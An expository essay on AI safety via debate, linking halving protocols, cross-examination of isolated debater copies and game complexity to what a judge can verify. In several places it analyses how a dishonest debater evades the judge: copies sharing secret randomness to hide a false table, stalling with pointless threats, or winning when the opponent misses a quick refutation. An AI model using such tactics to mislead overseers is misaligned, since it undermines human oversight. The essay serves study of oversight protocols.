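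Bob can follow a simple rule. He runs the program himself and compares his midpoint with Alice's. If hers is right, he disputes the second half, and if it is wrong, he disputes the first. Either way, the part in dispute begins with a true state and ends with a false one. By the end, a single step leads from a true state to a false one, and the judge's check exposes it. (The protocol printed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has this the wrong way round. When Bob marks the first half as false, it sends the debaters to the second. The proof needs the opposite.)

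In a debate over a simulation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, Alice first states the final state. The dispute is then settled in 40 exchanges, each a midpoint and a choice, for 81 moves in all. About a billion steps are still in dispute after 10 exchanges, about a million after 20, and 1,024 after 30. If each state takes 1,000 bits to write down, the 40 midpoints fill 5 kilobytes. A judge who worked through the whole simulation by hand, at one step a minute, would need about two million years.

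A computer that runs a billion steps per second would finish the simulation in about 18 minutes. Alice can avoid storing a trillion states by saving the midpoint state during her first run, then rerunning the program from the start of each disputed half to its middle. These reruns get shorter each time and together take less than half as long as the first run.

Computer scientists use the same method to check work done by untrusted machines. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) showed that a weak client who gives a job to several servers can always find the correct result if at least one server is honest. Their main protocol takes logarithmically many rounds. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a protocol of this kind is used commercially to give competing parties a reason to be truthful.

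Halving also protects money on rollups, services that process transactions outside a blockchain and report the results to it. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how the parties to a dispute narrow it down to one instruction, which the blockchain then checks. For Arbitrum, a rollup holding assets worth about $10 billion, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party needs to post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute.

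### Savitch's theorem

The idea of splitting a computation at a guessed midpoint goes back to Walter Savitch's 1970 proof about nondeterministic machines. Such a machine may have several possible next steps, and it accepts if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Savitch showed that an ordinary machine can solve the same problem with at most about the square of the memory. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so nondeterminism adds no power when memory is polynomial.

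Savitch's algorithm checks whether a machine can get from state *A* to state *B* in at most 2ⁱ steps by trying every possible midpoint. For each one, it tests the first half and then the second in the same way, reusing the same memory. With 100-bit states and up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, there are 100 levels of halving, and storing one midpoint per level takes 10,000 bits. But the algorithm may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ midpoints and test two halves for each at every level, or about 10³⁰⁴⁰ tests in total.

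A debate avoids this search because Alice names only one midpoint at each level and Bob only one half.

The theorem also shows that halving works for questions about what is possible when a process involves choices, such as whether a sliding-block puzzle has a solution. Alice states a position halfway through her solution, and Bob says which half is impossible. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one half is impossible whichever midpoint she states. Alice can choose any route here because the question is only whether one exists, but her choice matters when the question is what a process will actually do.

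### When halving fails

Alice has to be able to write down the whole state, because a summary may not be enough. Suppose she claims that a chess game could go from one position to a certain checkmate in 40 moves, and describes the midpoint only as "White is a rook up". The game might reach one position in which White is a rook up, while the checkmate is reachable only from another. Bob then can't call either half false, even though no single midpoint position connects them.

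During neural network training, the state includes all the network's adjustable numbers and can take up many gigabytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces each state with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Two companies train the same network, and if their results differ, a referee compares their hashes to find the first training step where they diverge. The companies then compare hashes within that step until they reach a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee runs. Checking one operation can take about a hundredth of the computing needed for the whole step.

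Verde also uses fewer rounds than halving, because each company sends up to about 100 hashes at a time. If the companies save 20 states at each level, they rerun less than 6 per cent of the training during a dispute. For a network with eight billion parameters, this takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage. Saving 100 states reduces the rerun to about 1 per cent but takes a few terabytes.

Hashes are safe only if nobody can find two different states with the same hash. A debater with unlimited computation could find such a pair, so this solution works for real systems but not in the idealised model.

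The process must also be deterministic, which is hard to guarantee because computers round the results of sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so two honest companies can end up with different networks, and the referee would wrongly find one at fault. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, but it made training and running a Llama language model with about a billion parameters roughly 60 per cent slower on one type of chip.

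Randomness causes a more serious problem. Alice could claim that 40 coin tosses all came up heads, and Bob could not point to any single toss as impossible. Random simulations therefore need a different protocol.

Finally, Alice has to know the true midpoints. Suppose she has read that there are 18 primes up to 64 but doesn't know how many are up to 32. She guesses 12, which leaves 6 for the other half. Both figures are false, so Bob wins even though 18 is correct. An AI system that gets answers right by recognising patterns could lose in the same way.

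For very long computations, no real debater could find the midpoints by running the program. Going from 2⁴⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ lengthens the debate from 40 exchanges to 100, but makes Alice's run about 10¹⁸ times as long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* criticises the original proposal for assuming that the honest side can simulate exponentially many steps.

### Debates about averages

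Even a simple average over a large data set takes a debate of at least logarithmic length, according to Irving and colleagues. Suppose there are 2²⁰ patient records, about a million, with an average score of 50, and Alice claims that the average is 52. She gives an average for each half of the records, and the judge checks that the two figures average 52. Bob disputes one half, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 halvings there is one record left, and the judge looks it up.

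Alice can't hide her error by spreading it over many records. Her overstatement for the whole set is the average of her overstatements for the two halves, so she must overstate at least one half by 2 or more. If Bob always picks the half with the larger overstatement, he reaches a record that she overstates by at least 2. The judge can therefore allow for some rounding and still catch her.

Changing any record could change the average, so the debate must be able to end at any of the million records. If Alice gives a fixed number of figures in each statement, each exchange can shrink the disputed set by at most a fixed factor. She needs 20 exchanges with two figures per statement, four with 32, and two with 1,024. The logarithmic minimum therefore applies only when statements are short. If Alice wrote out the whole calculation at once, Bob could name the faulty step in one move. *Debate is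 efficient with your time* uses this single-step challenge.

The judge also has to understand which records are in each subset. A range such as "records 1 to 524,288" is clear. If Alice divides the patients into mild and severe cases, the judge needs to know the size of each group and that every patient belongs to exactly one. Group averages of 40 and 60 give an overall average of 50 if the groups are equal in size, but 42 if nine-tenths of the patients are in the first group. If some patients are in neither group, both of Alice's group averages could be correct while her overall figure is wrong.

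Splitting by record number avoids these problems, but the debaters then have to compute averages over arbitrary sets, such as records 262,145 to 393,216. A system with only a general impression of the data might not be able to do this.

Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one part works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. For example, the medians of two halves don't determine the median of the whole. Alice could avoid this problem by claiming that a certain number of records are below 50 and a certain number are above, which turns the question into one about counts.

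### Long arguments and long proofs

Irving and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary arguments that look irreducibly long because each step depends on the one before. The debaters can rearrange such an argument into a shallow tree by stating the conclusion of the first half and then choosing which half to discuss. Repeating this turns a chain of 1,024 steps into a tree with ten levels.

This works if the conclusion of the first half includes everything the second half relies on. If a word such as "safe" changes meaning between the halves, the whole argument may be unsound even though each half is sound, as with the chess position described only by its extra rook.

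In a mathematical proof, a late step may rely on any earlier result, so writing down everything established by the midpoint would be hard. Irving and colleagues consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6.

By saying "first", Alice accepts everything before page 1,729. If she had only said that the lemma was wrong, she could say that Theorem 14.2 was wrong too, then attack whatever Bob used to defend it, and continue until the debate ran out of moves. As it is, attacking Theorem 14.2 would contradict her own claim, so she can only argue that the lemma does not follow from the earlier results, and the rest of the debate is about that one inference. An honest Alice therefore has to find the first mistake in the proof,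 not a later lemma that is false only because it relies on that mistake.

*How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted and Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) studies a game that makes this idea precise for propositional logic. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) describes the game as a trial. Sam claims that a formula can be false. Pavel has a proof that it is always true, and he questions Sam in front of a jury that knows only the basic rules of logic.

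1. Pavel asks whether all the lines of the proof are true. Sam has to say no, because the last line is the formula he rejects.
2. By repeated halving, Pavel finds a line such that Sam accepts all the lines before it together but rejects them once this line is included.
3. If that line is an axiom, a few more questions expose a contradiction.
4. Otherwise the line follows from a few earlier ones, and Pavel asks about those. If Sam rejects one of them, he contradicts his answer about the lines before. If he accepts them all, a few more questions show that he has broken a basic rule of logic.

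For a proof of a million lines, this takes about 20 questions plus a fixed number at the end. Sam doesn't have to name the first flaw, because his answers commit him to one. Conversely, if Pavel can always catch Sam within *r* questions, the formula has a proof of size about 2ʳ. To be sure of catching Sam, Pavel therefore can't use many fewer questions than the logarithm of the shortest proof's length.

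The jury in this game can check each logical step mechanically, but a human judge may have to check steps containing terms they don't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see from the form of the argument that she is wrong. But mathematicians call left adjoints unique even when there are several versions with the same structure. A judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether "unique" has the same meaning throughout. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and left it to experiments to test whether people can judge such steps reliably.

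## Recognising games that are too long for any public debate

Halving reduces a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 100 exchanges, but it can't do the same for a game of 2¹⁰⁰ moves. A computation follows one path, so Alice can state its midpoint. A winning strategy is a tree with a reply to every move the opponent might make, so the position halfway through the game depends on how the opponent plays.

Suppose Bob can move to position L or position R, and Alice can win from both. If Alice says that play will pass through one of them, Bob can move to the other, so she would lose a halving debate about a game she can win. She can truthfully claim only that play will pass through L or R, and this list of positions can double every time Bob has a choice. After 40 choices, it may contain 2⁴⁰ positions, about a trillion.

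Halving worked for the sliding-block puzzle because Alice chose the whole route. If an opponent moved a block after each of her turns, she could no longer promise to reach any particular arrangement. The debaters could find the midpoint of such a game by playing the first half, but even that would be too long for a debate.

### How hard long games are

Alternating machines with polynomial memory and unlimited time solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. They correspond to games in which any position is short to write down, but play can last for exponentially many moves.

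An ordinary algorithm can solve such a game in exponential time by marking the positions from which Alice can force a win. If a position fits in *m* bits, there are at most 2ᵐ positions. The algorithm first marks those where Alice has already won, then goes through the whole list repeatedly, each time applying the usual rule for game trees to the marks from earlier passes. It stops when a pass adds no marks. Every other pass marks at least one new position, so about 2ᵐ passes are enough.

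In the other direction, a game can reproduce any computation of exponential length, even one whose memory is too large to write down. The computation can be laid out as a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell, where each entry depends on three entries in the previous row.

1. Alice claims that an entry in the last row says "accept".
2. She states the three earlier entries that produce it, and the judge checks that they do.
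3. Bob picks one of the three to dispute, and they repeat step 2 for that entry.
4. At the first row, which contains the question, the judge looks up the entry.

If an entry is false, at least one of the three entries that determine it is false too, so Bob can follow the error back to the start. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a position in this game takes only a little over 200 bits, enough for a row, a column and a symbol. But play lasts for 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The debaters can't skip to the middle row, because Bob's choices along the way determine which entry they dispute there.

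### Chess, checkers and Go

Some familiar board games are just as hard on large boards. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, proved that chess without a move limit is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Robson proved the same for Go in *The Complexity of Go* (1983) and for checkers in *N by N Checkers Is Exptime Complete* (1984). His result for Go assumes the simple ko rule, which only stops a player from immediately recreating the previous position. If the rules forbid repeating any earlier position, the exact complexity of Go is unknown.

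Limiting the number of moves makes these games easier to solve. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, showed that every problem in PSPACE translates into a Go position, and Storer (1983) showed the same for chess in *On the Complexity of Chess*. With a suitable polynomial limit on moves, a depth-first search of the game tree needs only polynomial memory, so both games are PSPACE-complete.

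One sign that a game has a polynomial limit on its length is that the players use something up as they move. Every move in Othello fills a square, so a game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs has at most 60 moves. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes Othello as PSPACE-complete. In Amazons, a player moves a queen, which then shoots an arrow that permanently blocks a square. *Lecture 19 Scribe Notes* (Demaine, 2014) lists Amazons among the games with polynomially many moves. In chess, by contrast, two kings can move around the board forever without using anything up. Unbounded two-player games are generally EXPTIME-complete, according to Demaine, and some variants are harder.

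Ordinary chess limits the length of a game by letting a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A game has at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves, so if the players always claim the draw, it lasts at most 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves by each side. A similar rule for larger boards, with a limit that grows polynomially with the size of the board, would put chess in PSPACE. But positions that White can win only by playing past the limit would become draws.

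Debates of polynomial length cannot decide chess without a move limit unless PSPACE = EXPTIME. If they could, chess would be in PSPACE, and so would every problem that translates into it, which means all of EXPTIME. Theorists widely expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Cross-examination

This limit applies to public debates, in which each debater sees everything the other says. Cross-examination goes further by letting the debaters or the judge question isolated copies of a debater. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed it to deal with vague arguments in debates between people. Their *Writeup* (2020) claims that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

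A copy that receives one question and knows nothing of the others can base its answer only on that question, so isolated copies act as a fixed table of answers. If questions are 100 bits long, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The copies commit Alice to all of these entries without her having to write them out.

The proof by Barnes and colleagues concerns a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has states too large to fit in the transcript. Alice claims a false final state. When Bob asks for a midpoint, she can only describe it loosely. After another halving, the states at the ends of the disputed part may be vague too. Exponentially many exact midpoints may then fit the start and exponentially many may fit the end, even though none fits both. Bob knows there is an error, but polynomially many questions aren't enough for him to find which half contains it.

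Cross-examination solves this as follows.

1. Someone copies Alice at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask a copy for a single bit, such as bit 7 of the state after step 1,000.
2. For each bit, there is an answer that the copies give more than half the time. Together, these answers define an exact state for every step.
3. Bob knows which answers the copies tend to give, because the proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. He uses halving as if Alice had written out all the states.
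4. The debaters reach a single false step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.
5. Alice states those bits. If they match the table, the judge sees that the step is false. If she changes one, Bob questions fresh copies until one contradicts her.

Each copy contradicts her with probability above one half, so the chance that none of ten copies contradicts her is less than 1 in 1,000.

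Barnes and colleagues write out only the case where every bit has a majority answer, but the other case is easy to add. If the copies are evenly split on a bit, the chance that ten of them agree is 1 in 512, so Bob can almost always show the judge two that disagree.

Bob could also skip the halving and name the faulty step straight away, as in the single-step challenge from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ steps to choose from, he needs only 100 bits to give the step's number.

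This covers computations that take exponential time. To reach NEXP, Alice's copies must also hold a proof of exponential length. Suppose a short program specifies which pairs of points are linked in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and we want to know whether the points can be coloured red, green and blue so that no two linked points have the same colour. Each copy of Alice gives the colour of one point. If no such colouring exists, any table of colours must give some linked pair the same colour. Bob names that pair, and the judge asks a separate copy for the colour of each point. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into a question of this kind.

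If only Alice has copies, the debate can't go beyond NEXP, because a machine could guess her whole table and then work backwards through the rest of the debate in exponential time. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a ranking of proposals for training safe AI, gives NEXP only as a lower bound for debate with cross-examination. When Bob has copies too, the debate can also decide problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs, since his copies can hold those proofs.

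### Labelling the positions of a long game

A similar table can settle a game with no move limit. The following construction is an illustration, not a published protocol. Alice claims that she can force a win from the starting position. Each of her copies sees one position and answers either "won within *r* moves", for some number *r*, or "not won". The labels have to follow four rules:

- The starting position has a number.
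- A position has the number 0 only if Alice has already won there.
- If Alice moves from a position numbered above 0, at least one next position has a smaller number.
- If Bob moves from a position numbered above 0, there is at least one next position and all of them have smaller numbers.

Bob names one position. The judge asks separate copies for the labels of that position and the positions that can follow it, then checks the labels against the rules.

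If Alice can force a win, she can number each position by the pass on which the marking algorithm would mark it, counting the initial marking as 0. These labels follow every rule, so Bob loses. If she can't force a win, no set of labels can follow all the rules. Suppose one did, and the starting position had the number 1,000. Alice could always move to a smaller number, and every move open to Bob would also lead to a smaller number. The number would therefore reach 0 within 1,000 moves and Alice would win, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one label must break a rule, and Bob can name its position.

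The numbers stop Alice from counting endless play as a win. In the game below, Alice has to move from P to Q. Bob can then move back to P or go to W, where Alice wins. He can keep returning to P forever, so she can't force a win.

| Position | Who moves | Next positions | Alice's label without a number | Alice's label with a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Alice | Q | won | won within 4 moves |
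| Q | Bob | P or W | won | won within 3 moves |
| W | nobody | none | won | won within 0 moves |

Without numbers, the judge would find nothing wrong. P seems to be won because Q is, and Q seems to be won because both P and W are. With numbers, P's number must be larger than Q's, and Q's must be larger than P's, which is impossible. Here Bob names Q, since he can move from there to P, which raises the number from 3 to 4.

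The copies must not know which position Bob named. If they did, they could give P the number 4 when the judge checked P and the number 2 when the judge checked Q, and Alice would pass both checks.

For chess on an ordinary board, the table would be enormous, but the judge would read very little of it. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2²³⁷. Recording whose turn it is doubles this to about 4 × 10⁷¹ entries, ignoring castling and en passant. A label fits in about 240 bits. No chess position known to be reachable in play has more than 218 legal moves, so for such a position the judge reads at most 219 labels, or less than 7 kilobytes.

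Some long games don't need copies. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of a trillion, and whoever takes the last match wins. Bob goes first. The game lasts at least 333 billion moves, but Alice can win by always leaving a multiple of four. She can write a short program that labels every position, using the number of matches left as *r* whenever she can force a win. Bob then names a position, and the judge runs the program on it and on the positions one move later, so the debate takes two moves. If every game with exponentially many moves had such a program, two-move debates would decide every problem in EXPTIME, and the polynomial hierarchy would contain all of PSPACE.

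### Refereed games with private messages

Theorists studied games with hidden information long before AI debate. In a refereed game, two players with unlimited computation argue opposite answers before a polynomial-time referee, who can send each of them private messages. In an exchange, the referee sends each player a question, and each answers without seeing the other's reply. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys what these games can decide.

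| What the players know | Exchanges | Problems that such games decide |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Messages are private, and both players remember their own | one | PSPACE |
| Messages are private, and both players remember their own | polynomially many | EXPTIME |
| Messages are private, and only Alice forgets her earlier ones | polynomially many | NEXP |
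| Messages are private, and only Bob forgets his earlier ones | polynomially many | coNEXP |

coNEXP contains the problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Kilian proved the results for players who remember. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had proved those for forgetful players two years earlier.

A single private exchange can therefore decide as much as a public debate with polynomially many moves. Public debates with a fixed number of moves stay within the polynomial hierarchy. An online catalogue of complexity classes lists as open whether private games with any constant number of turns stay within PSPACE.

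The difference between EXPTIME and NEXP comes from the players' memory. A player who remembers earlier questions can adapt later answers to them. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that when both players remember, an algorithm can find their optimal play in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree is exponentially large, so this takes exponential time. A player who forgets has to give the same answer to a question whatever came before it, as an isolated copy does, so the answers form a fixed table. Choosing the best table means making many answers fit together, as with the colours in the network, and this is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

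The theorem about a forgetful Alice supports Barnes and colleagues' later claim about cross-examination. Feigenbaum reports only an almost exact result for games where both players forget, so the exact power of cross-examining both debaters is less clear.

Feige and Kilian's methods may not work for a judge who relies on people. They use algebra that needs the judge's procedure in explicit form, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes them as "non-relativizing", meaning they can fail when the computation includes a black box. The catalogue's main entry on refereed games, also titled *Class Description*, notes that EXPTIME remains an upper limit with any black box, but it states equality with EXPTIME only for games without one. Single-step challenges, like halving, avoid this problem because the judge can ask a person about the disputed step.

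### What the copies must be able to do

Isolating copies of a language model is fairly simple. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests running the same model several times, or removing the earlier messages from its context. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), someone saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so the copy can't know which part of the argument the debaters later disputed. The questions also need a standard wording, since a hint about why the judge is asking would let the copies adapt their answers.

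Answering consistently is harder. In the chess construction, copies that answer at random could pass a check by luck, so the judge might put each question to 20 copies and rule against Alice if any disagree. For 219 positions, this means 4,380 answers. If honest copies make one independent error in every 10,000 answers, there is a 35 per cent chance of at least one error, which can lose Alice the debate. With one error per million answers, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. A single error is also risky under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested with people, because a debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

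People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two as a substitute, but had not tested the idea. Bob's teammate leaves the room, then returns to answer Alice's question after seeing only the debate and notes up to the statement she is asking about. Alice's teammate sees both this answer and Bob's, and has to guess which came from Bob's teammate. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. A reader pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose the debate would do better to challenge an answer, even an honest one.

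Training could also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues suspect the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose if they choose differently. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, but teammates who choose separately at random differ two-thirds of the time. Teammates could avoid this by sharing a secret random choice before the game.

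Similarly, each player in Feigenbaum's model picks a complete strategy at random before play begins. In cross-examination, however, Alice's copies could use a shared secret random choice to pick one of many false tables, each with an error in a different place. Bob would know that the table was false, but not which position to name. The simple constructions therefore need either copies that share no secret random choice or a Bob who can see it.

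## Letting a debater prove that the debate is too short

A public debate will sometimes be too short to finish a game. Irving and colleagues want the honest response in that case to be an admission of ignorance. If the debaters had to name a winner, some of their answers would be wrong and the judge could not tell which. But a debater who could win by pleading ignorance on any question would never have to answer any of them. The judge should therefore reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater also shows that it is justified.

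For games, a debater can show this directly. Suppose the question is who wins a game with no fixed length, and the debate has 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle it. Bob disagrees, so they play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough. If the game is still going after 100 moves, Alice has shown that its result depends on lines of play too deep for the debate, even though she may well be losing.

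### Forced wins within *d* moves

To make "too few moves" exact, call the players of the game White and Black, because either debater may have to play either side. Each turn by one player is one move, and a position with no legal moves counts as finished. White has a forced win within *d* moves if one of the following is true:

- White has already won.
- The game is still going, *d* is at least 1, it is White's turn, and at least one next position is a forced win for White within *d* − 1 moves.
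- The game is still going, *d* is at least 1, it is Black's turn, and every next position is a forced win for White within *d* − 1 moves.

Swapping the colours gives the definition for Black. A position is undecided at depth *d* if neither side has a forced win within *d* moves.

White and Black can't both have a forced win from the same position. If they did, each could follow its own winning strategy in a single game, and both would win.

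The set of undecided positions shrinks or stays the same as *d* grows. A side that can win in at most 100 moves can also win in at most 101, so a position decided at one depth remains decided at every greater depth.

If White has no forced win within *d* moves, Black can keep White from winning for that long. On White's turn, every move leads to a position where White has no forced win within *d* − 1 moves, since otherwise White would have a forced win within *d*. On Black's turn, at least one move leads to such a position, and Black plays it. If Black does this every turn, White will not have won when the *d* moves run out or the game ends.

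These ideas are much older than AI debate. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo asked when White can force a win at chess in at most *r* moves, and how long a losing player can postpone checkmate. He counted single moves, as we do here. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes an English translation of his paper. The fact that a player can hold out whenever the opponent has no forced win is often called Zermelo's theorem, but Larson (2008) points out in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b* that Zermelo relied on it without giving an argument.

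Zermelo also claimed that a forced win never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that if a position came up twice, White could win sooner by playing the first time as he had played the second time. Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might reply differently the first time, and Zermelo answered with a better proof. If the quickest forced win from some position takes 50 moves, there must be another position from which it takes 49, another with 48, and so on down to 0, which makes 51 different positions. A game with *N* positions therefore has no forced win that needs *N* moves or more.

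A position still undecided at depth *N* − 1 is therefore undecided at every depth, because neither side can ever force a win. This is the case in the small game where Bob could return to position P forever. When Alice proves that a position is undecided at depth 100, she doesn't show whether it is undecided at every depth or whether one side could win on move 102.

The definition also treats a game drawn after ten moves as undecided. For a question such as "Can White force a win?", counting every finished draw as a win for Black avoids this.

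### A debate of *d* + 1 moves about whether *d* moves are enough

Suppose Alice claims that a position is undecided at depth *d*.

1. Bob names the side that he thinks can win quickly, White or Black.
2. Bob plays that side and Alice plays the other, for at most *d* moves.
3. If Bob's side has won, the judge declares Bob the winner. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's claim is false, one side has a forced win within *d* moves, so Bob names that side and wins. If her claim is true, neither side has such a win, so Alice can avoid losing for *d* moves whichever side he names. The debate therefore gives the right verdict under optimal play. The judge only has to check whether the moves are legal and whether the game is over, not estimate who is ahead.

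Naming a side takes one move, so the debate needs *d* + 1 moves. If Bob names the side that moves first, he can name it and play its first move in one statement, and *d* moves are enough. A debate with a strict limit of 100 moves can therefore test depth 99 in every case, but depth 100 only when Bob's side moves first. Since there are only two sides, the debaters could also hold two debates of *d* moves, one for each side, and Alice would have to hold out in both.

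Bob needs to be able to choose which side he plays. Suppose the rules always gave him White, in a position where Black can win in five moves. Alice could claim that the position was undecided and then play Black without losing. She would win the debate although her claim was false. If Bob can choose, he takes Black and wins in five moves.

The same game can test the other two answers Alice might give.

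| Alice's answer | Who plays which side | Alice wins the debate if |
|---|---|---|
| White can win within *d* moves | Alice plays White | White wins within *d* moves |
| Black can win within *d* moves | Alice plays Black | Black wins within *d* moves |
| Neither side can win within *d* moves | Bob picks a side, and Alice plays the other | Bob's side does not win within *d* moves |

Exactly one of these answers is true of any position, and under optimal play Alice wins only by giving the true one. An unfinished game always counts against the debater who said that somebody could win quickly. Other rules for scoring unfinished debates give the losing side different reasons to delay.

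### Two trees that differ in one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with two small game trees whose endpoints are numbers. Max wants a high number and Min wants a low one. Max opens by going left or right, and Min replies. Max may then have one more choice.

| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Max goes left | Min chooses 7 or 2 | Min chooses 7 or 2 |
| Max goes right | Min chooses 4, or lets Max choose 5 or 1 | Min chooses 10, or lets Max choose 5 or 1 |
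| Value of the tree | 4 | 5 |

In both trees, going left gives Max only 2. In the first tree, going right gives Max 4, since Min would rather accept 4 than let Max choose 5. In the second tree, Min would rather let Max choose 5 than accept 10, so going right gives Max 5.

The debate is about the claim that the value is at most 4, and it allows only two moves. Min wins if the endpoint is 4 or less, and otherwise Max wins.

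In the first tree, Min can win within two moves by answering left with 2 and right with 4, which avoids the tree's three-move lines. The claim is therefore true, and anyone who pleads ignorance loses to a debater playing Min.

In the second tree, Min still wins if Max goes left. If Max goes right, Min can either end the game by choosing 10, which loses, or let Max choose between 5 and 1, which takes a third move. So Min has no forced win within two moves. Max has none either, because Min can answer left with 2 and answer right by giving Max the further choice. Alice can therefore prove that the position is undecided at depth 2. With a third move, Max would choose 5 and show that the claim is false.

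The proof of ignorance doesn't show who would have won. If the 5 in the second tree were a 3, the tree's value would be 3 and the claim would be true, but every two-move debate would look the same as before.

Whether ignorance is justified also depends on the claim, because a debate that is too short for an exact answer may still be long enough to settle a rougher one. In the second tree, two moves are enough to show that the value is between 2 and 10, because Max can secure at least 2 by going left and Min can keep the result to 10 or less. A debater who said that the claim "at most 12" could not be settled would therefore lose. In the first tree, two moves narrow the value to between 2 and 4, so "at most 4" is settled but "at most 3" is not.

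### A losing side with interruptions

Next, suppose White has a single winning plan, which forces a win in 60 moves, counting both sides, if Black never interrupts it. Black can interrupt *k* times by making a threat that White has to answer, like a check in chess that leads nowhere. Each interruption adds two moves and changes nothing else, so if Black uses them all, the win takes 60 + 2*k* moves.

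| Interruptions | Moves White needs | After 100 moves of play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | White has won |
| 10 | 80 | White has won |
| 20 | 100 | White has won on the last move |
| 21 | 102 | The game is unfinished |
| 30 | 120 | The game is unfinished |

With up to 20 interruptions, "undecided at depth 100" is false, and Bob refutes it by playing White. From 21 onwards it is true, although White's win is just as certain as before. (Black moves first here, since White makes the last of an even number of moves. If Bob had to spend one of the 100 moves on naming his side, the limit would fall to 19 interruptions.)

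In this game, lengthening the debate by two moves for each further interruption solves the problem. But suppose the interruptions are numbered, and using one makes all the lower-numbered ones available again. Black can then use four of them 15 times in all, like a four-digit binary counter running down from 15 to 0. This brings White's total to 90 moves. With five, Black can interrupt 31 times, and White needs 122 moves. Each additional numbered interruption roughly doubles the delay, so with 100 of them no debate of practical length would be long enough.

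### Very long games that don't matter

A game can be extremely long without being hard to settle. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go, where professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves. In the forum post *The longest professional game*, macelee (2021) reported a 431-move game that had just broken the record. Contributors to an older thread, *19x19 game with most moves*, had found a 405-move game from 1839 and a 411-move game from 1950. According to macelee, the players could have extended the record game by six moves, because each had one more "ko threat" left. A ko threat is an interruption of the kind described above, a move the opponent has to answer before the fight over a disputed point goes on.

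The rules allow far longer games. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, construct games on the standard 361-point board that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, under a rule that forbids repeating a position. They divide the board into two connected regions of 103 points each, with the other 155 points each touching both regions. Black fills the first region and some subset of the 155 points. The game then runs through all 2¹⁵⁵ subsets, changing one point at a time.

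Black adds a point to the selection by placing a stone on it. Black cannot drop a point by removing a stone, so White fills the second region and all the unselected points, which captures every black stone. White's stones now mark the points outside the selection, and White drops a point by placing a stone on it. To add points again, Black has to fill the first region and capture White's stones. Each change of colour takes at least 103 moves, and the total is more than 103 × 2¹⁵⁴, or about 2.4 × 10⁴⁸.

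No player who wanted to win would play such a game, in which one side passes repeatedly and lets its stones die while the other fills half the board. These lines are deep but unimportant, because at least one player can do better by leaving them. White has a forced win within 300 moves if White can win by then however Black plays, even if the two players could together keep the game going for 10⁴⁸ moves.

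The length of the longest possible game is therefore a poor guide to how long a debate must be. The length of professional games is also an uncertain guide, because professionals play to win and can resign when they see that their position is lost. A debater rewarded for reaching move 401 has a reason to play every pointless threat on the board. The length a debate needs depends on how long a determined loser can hold out, which records of ordinary games don't show.

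### When an unfinished game proves less than it seems to

The argument assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will achieve it. If Bob overlooks a quick win, the game is unfinished after 100 moves, and the judge accepts a false claim that the position is undecided. The transcript looks the same as one from a position with no quick win.

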